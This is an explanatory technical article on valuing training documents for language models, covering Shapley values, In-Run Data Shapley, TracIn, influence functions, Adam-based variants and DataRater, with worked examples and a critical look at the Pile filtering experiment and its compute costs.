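A document's contribution is hard to measure because it depends on the other documents in the corpus. Suppose a corpus contains two identical copies of a recipe and one bus timetable. Training on either copy of the recipe, or on both, lowers the validation loss by 0.6, and training on the timetable lowers it by a further 0.3. A simple test called leave-one-out removes one document, retrains the model and measures how much the loss rises. Removing the timetable raises the loss by 0.3, but removing one copy of the recipe leaves it unchanged because the other copy is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives both copies a value of zero, although the recipe accounts for two thirds of the improvement.

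The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, averages over every order in which the documents could join the training set. Whichever copy of the recipe comes first adds 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.3. The timetable always adds 0.3. For a document z in a set of N documents, the formula is

φ(z) = (1/N) × Σ A(k), summed over k = 0 to N − 1

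where A(k) is the average of U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S) over all sets S of k other documents. U(S) is the utility of a set, for example how far training on it lowers the validation loss.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- **Null player:** a document that never changes the utility, whatever it joins, gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two documents that have the same effect on every set get the same value.
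- **Linearity:** if the utility is a sum of several utilities, the value is the sum of the corresponding values. A document's value for a whole validation set is therefore the sum of its values for each validation text.
- **Efficiency:** the values of all documents add up to the utility of the full set.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the idea to machine learning, with data points as the players and the trained model's performance as the winnings. They stress that a data point has no universal value, because its value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the data. In one test they valued patient records from 22 British health centres, and the records from Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. The likely reason is that age was the best predictor of colon cancer overall, but in Nottingham the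 ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly.

### Why retraining is infeasible for language models

Computing U(S) means training a model on S. A set of N documents has 2^N subsets, so even 20 documents would take over a million training runs. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the number of runs by sampling. They put the data in a random order, add one point at a time, retrain after each addition, and stop once further points hardly change the result. They repeat this for many random orders and average each point's effect.

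That is still far too much work for a language model. According to an early version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, one training run of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, takes about four days on a single A100 chip. A thousand such runs would take 11 years, and a thousand runs is not many. Wang and colleagues used a thousand runs to value just 1,000 images, some of them deliberately mislabelled, and the resulting Shapley values were poor at picking out the wrong labels, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In-Run Data Shapley scored 0.68 with one training run, and a simpler method based on each image's nearest neighbours did best, at 0.76.

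Even with more compute, random differences between training runs can hide the effect of one document. Two runs on the same data end differently because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. It is also unclear which learning rate to use when training on a subset, since the best setting changes with the amount of data.

### The value of a document in one update step

In-Run Data Shapley avoids retraining by dividing the credit separately at each step of a single run. At step t the model has parameters w and receives a batch of documents. Write g_z for the gradient of document z's loss and g_val for the gradient of the validation loss, both at w. If the update had used only a subset S of the batch, the parameters would have moved to

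w(S) = w − η × G(S), where G(S) is the sum of g_z over the documents in S

and η is the learning rate. Wang and colleagues define the utility of S as the resulting change in validation loss. By that definition a helpful document has a negative value, yet they call the damaging text "negatively valued". To match the way they use the term, the formulas here define value as loss reduction, with the opposite sign:

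V(S) = ℓ_val(w) − ℓ_val(w(S))

Even a batch of 16 documents has 65,536 subsets, too many to test at every step. But a single update moves the parameters very little, so a Taylor expansion gives a good estimate of V:

V(S) ≈ η g_val · G(S) − (η²/2) G(S)ᵀ H G(S)

H is the Hessian of the validation loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. It describes how the validation gradient changes when the parameters change.

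The first-order version keeps only the first term. Each document then adds the same amount whichever others are present, so averaging over orders changes nothing:

first-order value of z = η g_val · g_z

A document has a positive value if its gradient points in broadly the same direction as the validation gradient.

The second term makes documents interact. Adding z to a set S changes that term by −(η²/2)(g_zᵀ H g_z + 2 g_zᵀ H G(S)). Averaged over all orders, every other document in the batch comes before z half the time, so on average G(S) is half the sum of the other documents' gradients. The half cancels the 2, which leaves

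second-order value of z = η g_val · g_z − (η²/2) g_zᵀ H Σ g_j, summed over every document j in the batch

Values are linear, so a document's value for the whole run is the sum of its values over the steps in which it was in the batch. The exact values of all documents add up to the total fall in validation loss, a property called efficiency.

For example, a batch might contain two documents, A with the gradient (2, 1) and B with the gradient (−3, 1). If the learning rate is 0.1 and the validation gradient is (1, 2), the first-order values are 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4 for A and 0.1 × (−3 + 2) = −0.1 for B.

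For the second-order values, let H be the identity matrix. The gradients sum to (−1, 2). The dot product of A's gradient with this sum is 0, so A keeps its value of 0.4. For B the dot product is 5, so its value falls by 0.005 × 5 to −0.125. Together the values come to 0.275. With a constant Hessian the expansion is exact, so one can check this by computing the loss reduction for every subset:

| Documents in the update | Loss reduction |
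|---|---|
| A alone | 0.375 |
| B alone | −0.150 |
| A and B | 0.275 |

If A comes first, it adds 0.375 and B then adds −0.1. If B comes first, it adds −0.15 and A then adds 0.425. The averages are 0.4 for A and −0.125 for B, which match the formula.

The second-order term also lowers the value of duplicates. In a batch of two copies of A, each copy is worth 0.35, but one copy alone would be worth 0.375. Wang and colleagues describe this as spreading the value among similar documents in the training set, but the sum covers only one batch. With batches of 16, as in their experiments, two copies of a web page would rarely be in the same batch.

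The approximations are accurate for single steps. Wang and colleagues tested them on GPT-2 by comparing them with Shapley values estimated from 1,000 random orders of a batch. At a learning rate of 0.0006, the highest in their training runs, the rank correlation was 0.99, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. The correlation fell to 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.005. The second-order term added little accuracy in a separate check against the actual change in loss.

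### The ghost dot-product

The first-order formula needs a separate gradient for each document, but ordinary training produces only the sum of the gradients in a batch, because chips run faster when they process the whole batch together. For a batch of 16 documents, computing the gradients one at a time would take 16 passes, and storing them would take 16 times as much memory as storing their sum. Wang and colleagues developed a method, called the ghost dot-product, that computes the dot products without forming the separate gradients.

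Most of a language model's parameters sit in linear layers, which multiply an input vector a by a matrix of weights. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients by working backwards through the layers, produces a vector b for each document, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is the outer product of a and b, a matrix that holds every entry of a multiplied by every entry of b. The dot product of two such matrices is simply

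(a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

For example, suppose one document has a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1), and the validation text has a = (2, 0) and b = (1, −1). The full gradients are the matrices [3, 1; 6, 2] and [2, −2; 0, 0], whose dot product is 6 − 2 = 4. The shortcut multiplies the dot product of the two a vectors by that of the two b vectors, which gives the same result, 2 × 2 = 4. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full gradient has about 2.4 million entries, while a and b together have 3,840.

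Text complicates this because a document has a pair of vectors for each token, and its gradient is the sum of the pairs' outer products. The dot product of two documents' gradients therefore involves every pair of token positions, so for sequences of T tokens it needs two T × T tables. This saves memory only if 2T² is smaller than the number of weights in the layer. At 1,024 tokens, 2T² is about 2.1 million, which is slightly less than the number of weights in the layer described above but more than the roughly 590,000 in a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs. For layers of the smaller size, the method computes the full gradients, but it still needs only one backward pass.

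To score a batch, the training program adds the validation text to it and runs backpropagation once on the combined batch. It computes the dot products from the stored vectors, then reuses those vectors to sum the gradients of the training documents alone, so the model never trains on the validation text. The validation text must still be ready before the run begins. The second-order version needs only one more backward pass for the whole batch, because every document's formula contains the same vector, H multiplied by the summed gradients.

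Wang and colleagues measured the speed of each version while training GPT-2 on one A100 chip. The direct versions compute each document's gradient separately.

| Method | Training examples per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 |
| First-order, ghost | 70.5 |
| Second-order, ghost | 34.4 |
| First-order, direct | 4.2 |
| Second-order, direct | 1.8 |

First-order scoring cuts throughput by about 7%, and second-order scoring cuts it by just over half. The paper reports a gain of more than 30 times over the direct versions, but these figures imply about 17 times for first-order scoring and 19 times for second-order.

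### Influence functions and TracIn

Influence functions, a method from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to deep learning in 2017, estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. They use only the finished model:

rise in validation loss from removing z ≈ (1/N) × g_valᵀ K⁻¹ g_z

K is the Hessian of the training loss, and N is the number of training documents. The inverse of K converts a small change in the training set into the resulting shift in the parameters that minimize the training loss. GPT-2's K would have about 15 quadrillion entries, so every practical version approximates it.

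The influence-function formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but large models stop training well before that. Like leave-one-out, it underestimates the effect of documents that have copies in the data. Wang and colleagues add that removing one document barely changes a finished model, so the estimates are noisy. In their Pile experiment, influence functions also found text worth deleting, though slightly less well than In-Run Data Shapley.

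TracIn is much closer to In-Run Data Shapley. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from a model that trains on one example at a time. It defines a training example's influence as the total drop in loss on a test example during the steps that used that training example. It calls training examples with positive influence proponents and those with negative influence opponents. With a first-order approximation, each step contributes the learning rate times the dot product of the training and test examples' loss gradients, which is the first-order value above.

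Training on one example at a time is far too slow, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of influence methods, calls it unrealistic to assume that models are trained this way. With larger batches, Garima and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide the change in loss among the examples, so their method, TracIn, defines influence only for the first-order approximation, where the change is a sum of one term per example. The Shapley value agrees with TracIn at first order and also divides the change at second order, where the documents interact.

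The computation also differs. Garima and colleagues had no ghost dot-product, so they computed gradients only at a few saved checkpoints, and in their main image test they used only the model's last layer. The method still detected mislabelled images well. They changed 10% of the labels in a set of 50,000 images and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss, which tends to be high for mislabelled images. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions.

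Checkpoints are still a crude substitute for the full run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that using them may reduce accuracy, and Wang and colleagues object that the scores depend heavily on the choice of checkpoints. Garima and colleagues themselves found that different checkpoints helped identify different kinds of mislabelled image, probably because the model learned different classes at different times.

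### Scoring with SGD while training with Adam

The formulas for In-Run Data Shapley assume that the model is updated with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Wang and colleagues trained their models with AdamW, as most developers do, but scored the documents as though they had used SGD. They also used an SGD step as the reference when checking the scores' accuracy, so those checks don't measure how well the scores describe training with AdamW.

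Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v), and updates the parameters by

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. The division gives parameters with usually small gradients larger steps than SGD would, relative to the rest. The average m also carries a document's gradient into later updates.

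Dividing by √v can by itself reverse the sign of a document's value. In the worked example, B had the gradient (−3, 1) and a first-order value of −0.1. If √v is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the rescaled gradient is (−0.3, 1). Its dot product with (1, 2) is 1.7, so B's value becomes +0.17. A filter based on the SGD formula would delete B even though it helped.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, derived a version that accounts for this. They hold the running averages from the previous step fixed, replace the division with a linear approximation and drop the smallest terms. With value again defined as loss reduction, the result is

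value of z ≈ η g_val · (c₁ m / s) + η g_val · (c₂ g_z / s), where s = √v + ε

Here m and v are the averages from before the step, and c₁ and c₂ are known constants. The second term is the SGD formula with each entry of the gradient rescaled. Because the rescaling differs from entry to entry, the dot product no longer splits into two. However, the program can rescale the validation gradient once per layer and reuse the result for every document.

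*dattri-LLM* (2026) describes a software library for data attribution that uses the same technique with other kinds of rescaling. The library also splits a document's score among its tokens, which could show, for example, that one corrupted table was responsible for the low score of an otherwise useful article.

The Adam version is nearly as fast as ordinary training. On GPT-2, Ding and colleagues measured 92.41 training examples per second without scoring, 87.85 with their method, and 25.58 when they computed each document's gradient and update separately. Their method increased memory use by less than a megabyte, while the separate calculation used two and a half times as much memory as ordinary training.

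The formula's first term depends only on earlier steps and is the same for every document in the batch, so a document with a gradient of zero would still get a nonzero value. This flaw violates the null player condition and counts the effect of past gradients once for each document. The shared term doesn't change the ranking within a batch, but it can change the sign of a document's value, which would affect a filter that deletes every document with a negative value. A filter that deletes a fixed share of the lowest-scoring documents, as Ding and colleagues did in their pruning tests, would be less sensitive to it.

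### How much the choice of optimizer matters

Ding and colleagues used small models to compare their scores with the loss change from actual one-step Adam updates. The correlation was 0.999 for the Adam formula and 0.84 for the SGD formula. However, the paper's abstract gives 0.11 for the SGD formula and its introduction gives 0.74, so it is unclear how poorly that formula approximates Adam. The fast approximation had a correlation of 0.98 with the full Adam formula, but only 0.75 in the first ten steps, when the updates are least regular.

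They also estimated Shapley values by sampling and retraining, once with SGD and once with Adam, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.06. Some of that disagreement must be noise, since such estimates vary between runs even with the same optimizer.

Both teams ran a test that is easier to interpret. They took a training text, had a language model rewrite it to varying degrees, and used each rewritten version as the validation text. A good method should rank the original near the top of all the training texts. The table shows the original's average rank, where 1 is the best.

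| Validation text | Wang, SGD formula (of 320,000) | Ding, SGD formula (of about 1,000) | Ding, Adam formula (of about 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 166.4 | 3.4 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 150.0 | 6.6 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 192.6 | 96.6 |
| Similar topic | 145.6 | 233.0 | 69.4 |

In Ding and colleagues' test, the SGD formula often failed to find even a nearly identical text, but in Wang and colleagues' test it ranked the original first out of 320,000, even though the model was trained with AdamW. Among many differences between the experiments, Ding and colleagues used an 82-million-parameter model, about 350,000 tokens of training text and single sentences as validation texts, while Wang and colleagues used whole paragraphs from only three sources. The SGD formula retains some useful information about an AdamW run, but how much seems to depend on the setting.

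Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give stronger evidence that the optimizer matters. (The group includes Jiachen Wang, lead author of the In-Run paper.) They left an example out of a single update, replayed the rest of training and measured the difference in final loss. They compared this with estimates from an SGD formula and an AdamW formula, both of which follow a document's effect to the end of training. For GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia text, the rank correlations were 0.37 to 0.48 with the SGD formula and 0.73 to 0.84 with the AdamW formula, depending on the learning rate. For a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, they were 0.16 to 0.33 with SGD and 0.28 to 0.67 with AdamW.

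However, the formula that matches the optimizer does not always choose the best data. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) derives scoring rules for five optimizers and uses them to pick documents during pretraining. One of them, Lion, uses only the sign of each entry in a running average of gradients. A single document rarely changes those signs, so nearly all documents get the same score. When Fan and colleagues trained with another optimizer, Muon, AdamW's scoring rule picked better documents than Muon's own.

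### What a negative value says about the next run

In-Run Data Shapley counts only the immediate effect of each update. A document that introduces some mathematical notation might not lower the validation loss at first but make later documents easier to learn from. The method would credit the later documents for that improvement. The formulas that Deng and colleagues tested track these delayed effects, but their errors grow with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. Early documents in a long pretraining run are therefore the hardest to value with these formulas.

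Looking a few steps ahead can be a good compromise. When Deng and colleagues used scores to choose training images of handwritten digits, looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, and 25 steps worked best at 0.0001. Nobody knows how many steps would be best for pretraining a large language model.

A document's value also depends on when the model sees it during training. In large pretraining runs most documents appear once or a few times, so a document's value may come from a single step. Wang and colleagues found that values shrink towards zero as training goes on, because the model has less left to learn. The same page could have a large positive value at step 100 and a small negative one at step 15,000. Wang and colleagues say that a measure of data quality shouldn't depend on the random details of one run. In-Run Data Shapley includes those details because it is meant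 to explain a particular model.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, object more generally to using such scores as filters. Past contribution is not the same as future value, and estimating the effect of giving a document slightly more weight does not show the effect of removing it. The scores of individual documents also do not add up to the effect of removing them as a group. In the recipe example, each copy has a Shapley value of 0.3, but deleting one does not reduce performance, while deleting both reduces it by 0.6. Negative values have the same problem. Two copies of a misleading page may each have a value of −0.1, but deleting one might leave the damage almost unchanged. Finding out whether deleting all the negatively valued text helps requires training a second model without it.

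## The experiment that removed negatively valued text from the Pile

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 20,000 steps on a random subset of the Pile, about 10 billion tokens cut into sequences of 1,024. During training, they used In-Run Data Shapley to score each sequence against the Pile's validation set. About 16% of the sequences had negative second-order values. They deleted those sequences and trained another GPT-2 on the rest for 10,000 steps with the same settings. The second model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the first.

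Filtering by first-order values also saved about 25%. The second-order term therefore made no visible difference here, although computing it roughly doubles the training time.

Deleting text identified by influence functions also produced a gain, but a slightly smaller one. The comparison may have put influence functions at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues computed influence only on GPT-2's last linear layers, according to an early version of the paper. They criticise TracIn for a similar shortcut, which they think can bias the scores.

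They repeated the test with Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter model from a different family. The test loss again fell much faster on the cleaned text, but they show this only as curves and give no percentage.

### The scale of the experiment

Each step used 16 sequences, or 16,384 tokens, which gives these totals:

| Run | Steps | Sequences | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring run | 20,000 | 320,000 | 328 million |
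| Retraining on the cleaned text | 10,000 | 160,000 | 164 million |

The scoring run covered about 3% of the 10-billion-token subset, and the deleted 16% comes to roughly 51,000 sequences. On their project page, Wang and colleagues give smaller totals of 160,000 texts and about 160 million tokens. The figures would match if the first model processed every sequence twice, but neither account includes this detail.

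The experiment covers only the beginning of training. The second model saw about 1.3 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps, a fifth of the second run. A speed-up this early may shrink or reverse at a lower target loss, and low-quality text may harm larger models less.

Filtering also saved little training time in absolute terms. The second model reached a loss of 3.75 within its 10,000 training steps, so the first model must have reached it within about 13,300. Filtering therefore saved at most about 3,300 steps, or 12 minutes on one A100 chip at the speed Wang and colleagues measured for ordinary training.

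Much of this saving could have come from deleting text that was useless but not harmful. Suppose the model learns nothing from 16 of every 100 sequences. Then 8,400 steps on the cleaned text would include as many useful sequences as 10,000 steps on the original, a saving of 16%. The other 9 percentage points would need another explanation, such as the removal of sequences that undid earlier progress. This estimate is rough because it treats all useful sequences as equally helpful.

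### What the deleted text contained

Some of the deleted text was plainly junk. Wang and colleagues found many entries from PubMed Central, the Pile's collection of medical papers, that contained only blank spaces. They also show two of the lowest-scoring sequences, one made up of rows of comma-separated digits from 0 to 3 and the other a string of meaningless symbols, probably left over from web crawling.

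None of these examples contains ordinary English words, so a stop-word rule would have removed all of them without gradients and with almost no compute. Wang and colleagues did not compare their filter with such rules, so it is unclear how much of the 25% gain these simple rules could have produced.

Other deleted sequences looked normal. Wang and colleagues suspect that these simply differed from the validation text, and call for more representative validation sets. They do not report how many of the deleted sequences were junk, so the 16% is not an estimate of how much of the Pile is junk. It is also a share of sequences, which may contain only part of an article, rather than of whole documents.

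### Missing controls

For the Pile test, Wang and colleagues report no run with randomly deleted text, no repeated runs with different random seeds and no downstream benchmark.

A random-removal control would have served much the same purpose here as a second seed. Deleting a random 16% leaves the mix of text unchanged, and the roughly 269,000 remaining sequences are more than enough for 10,000 steps, so the loss curve should match the original except for chance differences. The experiment did not measure those differences, so the 25% figure has no margin of error.

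Several filtered models beat the original, which makes a fluke less likely. But all the filtered GPT-2 models were compared with the same original run, so if that run had turned out worse than usual by chance, every filter would have looked good. The Pythia test adds a second baseline.

*LoRIF* (2026), a study of large-scale data attribution, describes a more careful design. It ranks 232,585 blocks of Wikipedia text, removes up to a quarter of them, and retrains GPT-2 with three paired seeds for each removal. It also warns that filtered models take fewer steps if every model trains for the same number of epochs. With three epochs and batches of eight, removing a quarter of the blocks cuts the run from about 87,000 steps to 65,000. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because they compared models by number of steps.

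The paper's only comparison with random selection used small images. The researchers took 1,000 training images, 10% of them mislabelled, and trained an image classifier on the highest-valued part of the set. The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Share of images kept | Random choice | Highest second-order values |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35.0% | 34.2% |
| 40% | 46.1% | 47.3% |
| 60% | 52.5% | 54.4% |
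| 80% | 55.9% | 58.0% |

Removing the worst fifth helped, but keeping only the best fifth was no better than choosing at random. Wang and colleagues think selecting purely by score can make a dataset less diverse.

The only held-out text they name is the Pile's validation set, which they used for scoring. If they also measured the test loss on it, they tuned the filter to the same text they used to judge it. Even on separate test text from the Pile, a lower loss would not show that the model had become better at answering questions or writing code.

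### When the scoring run pays for itself

The 25% saving does not account for the time spent on the scoring run. At the measured speeds, a step takes about 1.08 times as long as an ordinary step with first-order scoring and about 2.2 times as long with second-order scoring. The following calculation uses the largest possible saving, 3,300 steps per run, and assumes that every later run trains on the same text and saves as many steps.

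| | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the scoring run, in ordinary steps | 21,600 | 44,300 |
| Steps saved by each later run | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| Later runs needed to recover the cost | 7 | 14 |

A developer could reduce the time spent on filtering by scoring less text. Since 84% of sequences survive the filter, 10,000 steps of cleaned text require only about 11,900 steps of scoring. The developer would then recover the time after four later runs with first-order values or eight with second-order values. If the developer needed the first model anyway, only the extra time for scoring would count, which for first-order values is about 1,600 steps, less than a single later run saves.

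Few developers train the same small model seven times, so reusing the scores for a larger model would make more sense. A training step takes about 3.3 times as much compute for a 410-million-parameter model as for GPT-2. If the larger model also saved 3,300 steps, two runs would save enough compute to offset first-order scoring with GPT-2. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether the scores in their Pythia test came from GPT-2 or from Pythia itself, so that test doesn't show whether scores transfer between models.

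Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution methods should be tested against baselines that use the same total compute. In this experiment, the unfiltered model would get extra training compute equal to what was spent on scoring the text. It could then train for about 31,600 steps, compared with 10,000 for the filtered model, and would almost certainly end with a lower loss.

### How a document's value changes during training

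Wang and colleagues also examined when different kinds of text help. They scored the training text against a single passage from a mathematics paper and added up the values for each component of the Pile over the first 10,000 steps. Scientific preprints had by far the largest share of the total value, much more than their share of the text. One high-scoring sequence was about particle physics, while a low-scoring one listed news headlines about San Diego.

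General web pages had a positive value in the first few steps, but it quickly turned negative and later approached zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that an untrained model can learn grammar and common knowledge from almost any ordinary text, which helps it predict mathematics too, and that once it has learned these basics, it gains more from specialised text. The later shift towards zero is less informative because the values of all components shrank as training went on.

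This is a problem for a filter that gives each sequence a single score. It could delete a web page that came late in the scoring run, even though the next model, which starts untrained, might learn from that page in its first steps. Showing general text first and specialised text later would suit this pattern better than deleting the general text. However, the evidence comes from one passage and one small model, and the effect may be weaker for a validation set as varied as the Pile's.

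### Comparing low-scoring text with random text

Ding and colleagues ran the random-removal control that the Pile experiment lacked. They trained DistilGPT2 (82 million parameters) on a full corpus, on the same corpus without a random 20%, and on the same corpus without the 20% that their Adam-based formula scored lowest. Validation loss was consistently lower after removing the low-scoring text than after removing random text.

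Both pruned datasets were the same size, so the difference must come from which text was removed or from chance. Ding and colleagues don't say how large the difference was or mention repeating the runs with other seeds. They also don't name the corpus or discuss how the pruned models compared with the model trained on all the text. So the test supports the ranking, but it does not show that deleting low-scoring text is better than keeping it.

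They did use three seeds in a related test, in which they trained a small language model to classify the sentiment of 5,000 short texts. The table shows its accuracy on 872 other texts after training with AdamW.

| Share removed | Lowest-scoring removed | Random removed | Highest-scoring removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 85.6% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 85.0% |

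The order is the same in every row, which suggests that the scores contain real information. But the advantage over random removal is small: at 20%, about three more correct answers out of 872. The comparison also lacks a model trained on all 5,000 texts.

### Influence over a full pretraining run

The experiments above all use short runs and a chosen validation set. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, studied much longer runs without using a validation set to define influence. They measure how far an update moves the model towards the parameters it has at the end of training. If θ is the current parameters, θ* the final ones and Δ the update, the contribution is the fall in squared distance:

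contribution = ‖θ* − θ‖² − ‖θ* − (θ + Δ)‖² = 2Δ · (θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖²

For example, suppose a model with two parameters starts at (0, 0) and ends at (3, 4), a squared distance of 25. A first update of (1, 0) reduces the squared distance to 20, so it contributes 5. A first update of (−1, 0.5) would instead increase it to 28.25 and contribute −3.25. To divide the contribution among the sequences in a batch, Nishida and colleagues assume plain SGD, although the models were trained with an adaptive optimizer.

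They applied this measure to 18 training runs on the Pile, with models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps. Wang and colleagues' scoring run processed only as much text as the first 156 of those steps.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, about 0–1% of sequences had a negative contribution during the first half of training, until step 70,000. That share rose to about 6% at step 90,000 and to 8–10% near the end. The average contribution was highest around step 40,000.

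These percentages aren't directly comparable to the 16% from Wang and colleagues, because a negative contribution here doesn't mean that the text raised validation loss. The final parameters also reflect any junk that the model learned to predict, so a junk sequence could have a positive contribution. A good document could also push the parameters away from their final values.

The kinds of text that contributed most also changed during training. Literature was relatively prominent early on, while text about science and computing became more prominent later. Text that a fully trained model predicted poorly contributed most in the middle of training, when the hardest fifth of the sequences accounted for about 25% of the normalised contribution and the easiest fifth for 15%. The pattern was broadly similar across model sizes and random seeds, except in one run where training was unstable.

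The early results are less certain than the later ones. Nishida and colleagues estimated contributions from saved checkpoints and checked the estimates by replaying parts of the smallest model's training. The rank correlation between the estimates and the exact values was 0.59 for steps 1,000 to 2,000 and 0.95 for steps 100,000 to 101,000.

Nishida and colleagues also did not consistently find the shift from literature to science when they scored the same text against validation sets from particular subjects. With a science validation set, for instance, scientific text was already strongly overrepresented among the highest-scoring sequences early in training. The researchers did not train a model without the negatively scored sequences, so their results do not show whether removing that text would speed up training or improve the final model.

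## Models trained to predict which documents help

The scoring run on the Pile scored only the sequences it processed, so scoring a whole corpus this way would mean training on all of it. It takes less compute to measure how a sample of documents affects training and then train a small model to predict that effect from the text. The small model can score new documents without computing gradients. It is used like a fastText quality classifier, but it learns from the measured effects on training instead of from examples that people chose as good.

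### How DataRater learns its scores

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, trained a scoring model, the rater, together with the language models it was meant to help. The rater is a transformer with 50 million parameters that reads a document and outputs one number. The language model in the loop, called the inner model, has 400 million parameters. One round works as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of documents, and the rater gives each a score φ.
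2. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The weight of document z is e^φ(z) / Σ e^φ(j), summed over every document j in the batch. Two documents with scores of 2 and 0 would get weights of 0.88 and 0.12.
3. The inner model takes a training step in which each document's gradient counts in proportion to its weight. It then takes another step on a new batch in the same way.
4. The program measures the updated inner model's loss on held-out text.
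5. The program computes how this loss depends on the rater's parameters and adjusts them to lower it.

The last step needs a meta-gradient, the gradient of a training result with respect to something that controls the training. To compute it, the program differentiates backwards through the inner model's updates. For a single update with plain SGD, the meta-gradient pushes the score of document z up by an amount proportional to

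η × (weight of z) × g_val · (g_z − g_avg)

Here g_avg is the weighted average gradient of the batch, and g_val is the gradient of the held-out loss after the update. The product η g_val · g_z has the same form as the first-order value in In-Run Data Shapley, so a document's score rises if its value is above the batch average and falls if it is below.

Documents A and B in the earlier example have dot products of 4 and −1 with the validation gradient. With equal weights, the average is 1.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the push on A's score is 0.1 × 0.5 × (4 − 1.5) = 0.125, and the push on B's score is −0.125. One small network produces all the scores, so a change that lowers B's score also tends to lower the scores of similar documents, including new ones.

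Using more than one inner update makes the calculation much harder, because the first update changes the parameters at which the model computes its next gradient, and the meta-gradient then involves second derivatives. Calian and colleagues tried going back through 1, 2, 4 and 8 updates and found that two worked about as well as more. Like In-Run Data Shapley, a rater trained this way gives little credit to text that helps only much later.

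They trained each rater with eight inner models at once and averaged the resulting adjustments. They also restarted the inner models from time to time so that the rater learned from models at different stages of training. Because the held-out text came from the same dataset as the training text, the rater was trained to help a model learn that dataset faster, whatever it contained.

### How much text DataRater removes

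To filter a corpus, the program draws more documents than it needs and discards those with the lowest scores. Calian and colleagues tried discarding 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and chose the rate that gave a 50-million-parameter model the lowest validation loss. The best rate for each dataset turned out to be the same for models of 150 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters. The largest models trained on about 25 billion tokens, with these results:

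| Dataset | Share removed | Validation loss, unfiltered → filtered | HellaSwag, unfiltered → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 2.08 → 2.03 | 41.5% → 46.2% |
| C4 before cleaning | 50% | 1.64 → 1.59 | 35.0% → 36.9% |
| C4 | 10% | 2.64 → 2.63 | 50.3% → 50.8% |

The losses are comparable only within a row. Across all datasets, model sizes and seven measures, filtering improved 73 of 84 results. One exception was accuracy on easy ARC questions, which fell from 38.3% to 36.0% for the largest model trained on uncleaned C4.

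The gain shrinks on cleaner data because filtering can save only the compute that would have gone to unhelpful text, and C4's rules had already removed much of that text. The remaining documents probably differ less in value, so small errors in the scores are more likely to make the filter remove useful text. The best filtering rate for C4 was the lowest that Calian and colleagues tried, so a lower rate might have worked as well.

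The low-scoring text in the Pile included character encoding and scanning errors, long stretches of blank space, tables of numbers and private encryption keys. Much of this resembles the junk that In-Run Data Shapley found. The rater also gave low scores to text in languages other than English, which makes up less than 3% of the Pile. Such text may be good, but it does little to improve performance on a validation set that is nearly all English.

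DataRater was a poor substitute for the hand-written rules used to clean C4. The largest model trained on C4 without DataRater scored 50.3% on HellaSwag, while the largest trained on uncleaned C4 with DataRater scored only 36.9%. This is probably because the rater for uncleaned C4 was trained to select text that improves a model's predictions of uncleaned C4, including its junk.

The improvement in validation loss was also smaller for larger models. On the Pile, the improvement shrank from 0.23 at 50 million parameters to 0.05 at 1 billion, though late in training even a 0.05 improvement can save a lot of compute.

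### DataRater's net compute savings

Calian and colleagues report that a model with 1 billion parameters trained on filtered data needed up to 46.6% less compute to match one trained on unfiltered data, a compute multiplier of about 1.9. This figure includes the compute used to score documents during the run. When filtering removes 75% of the data, the rater scores four tokens for every one the model trains on. Scoring them takes about 4 × 2 × 50 million = 400 million operations, or 7% of the 6 billion needed to train on one token.

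The 46.6% does not count meta-training, the process that produces the rater. Meta-training takes about 58.4% of the compute of one training run with 1 billion parameters. In the best case, the totals are as follows, in units of one unfiltered run:

| Filtered runs | Compute without DataRater | Compute with DataRater, including meta-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.25 |

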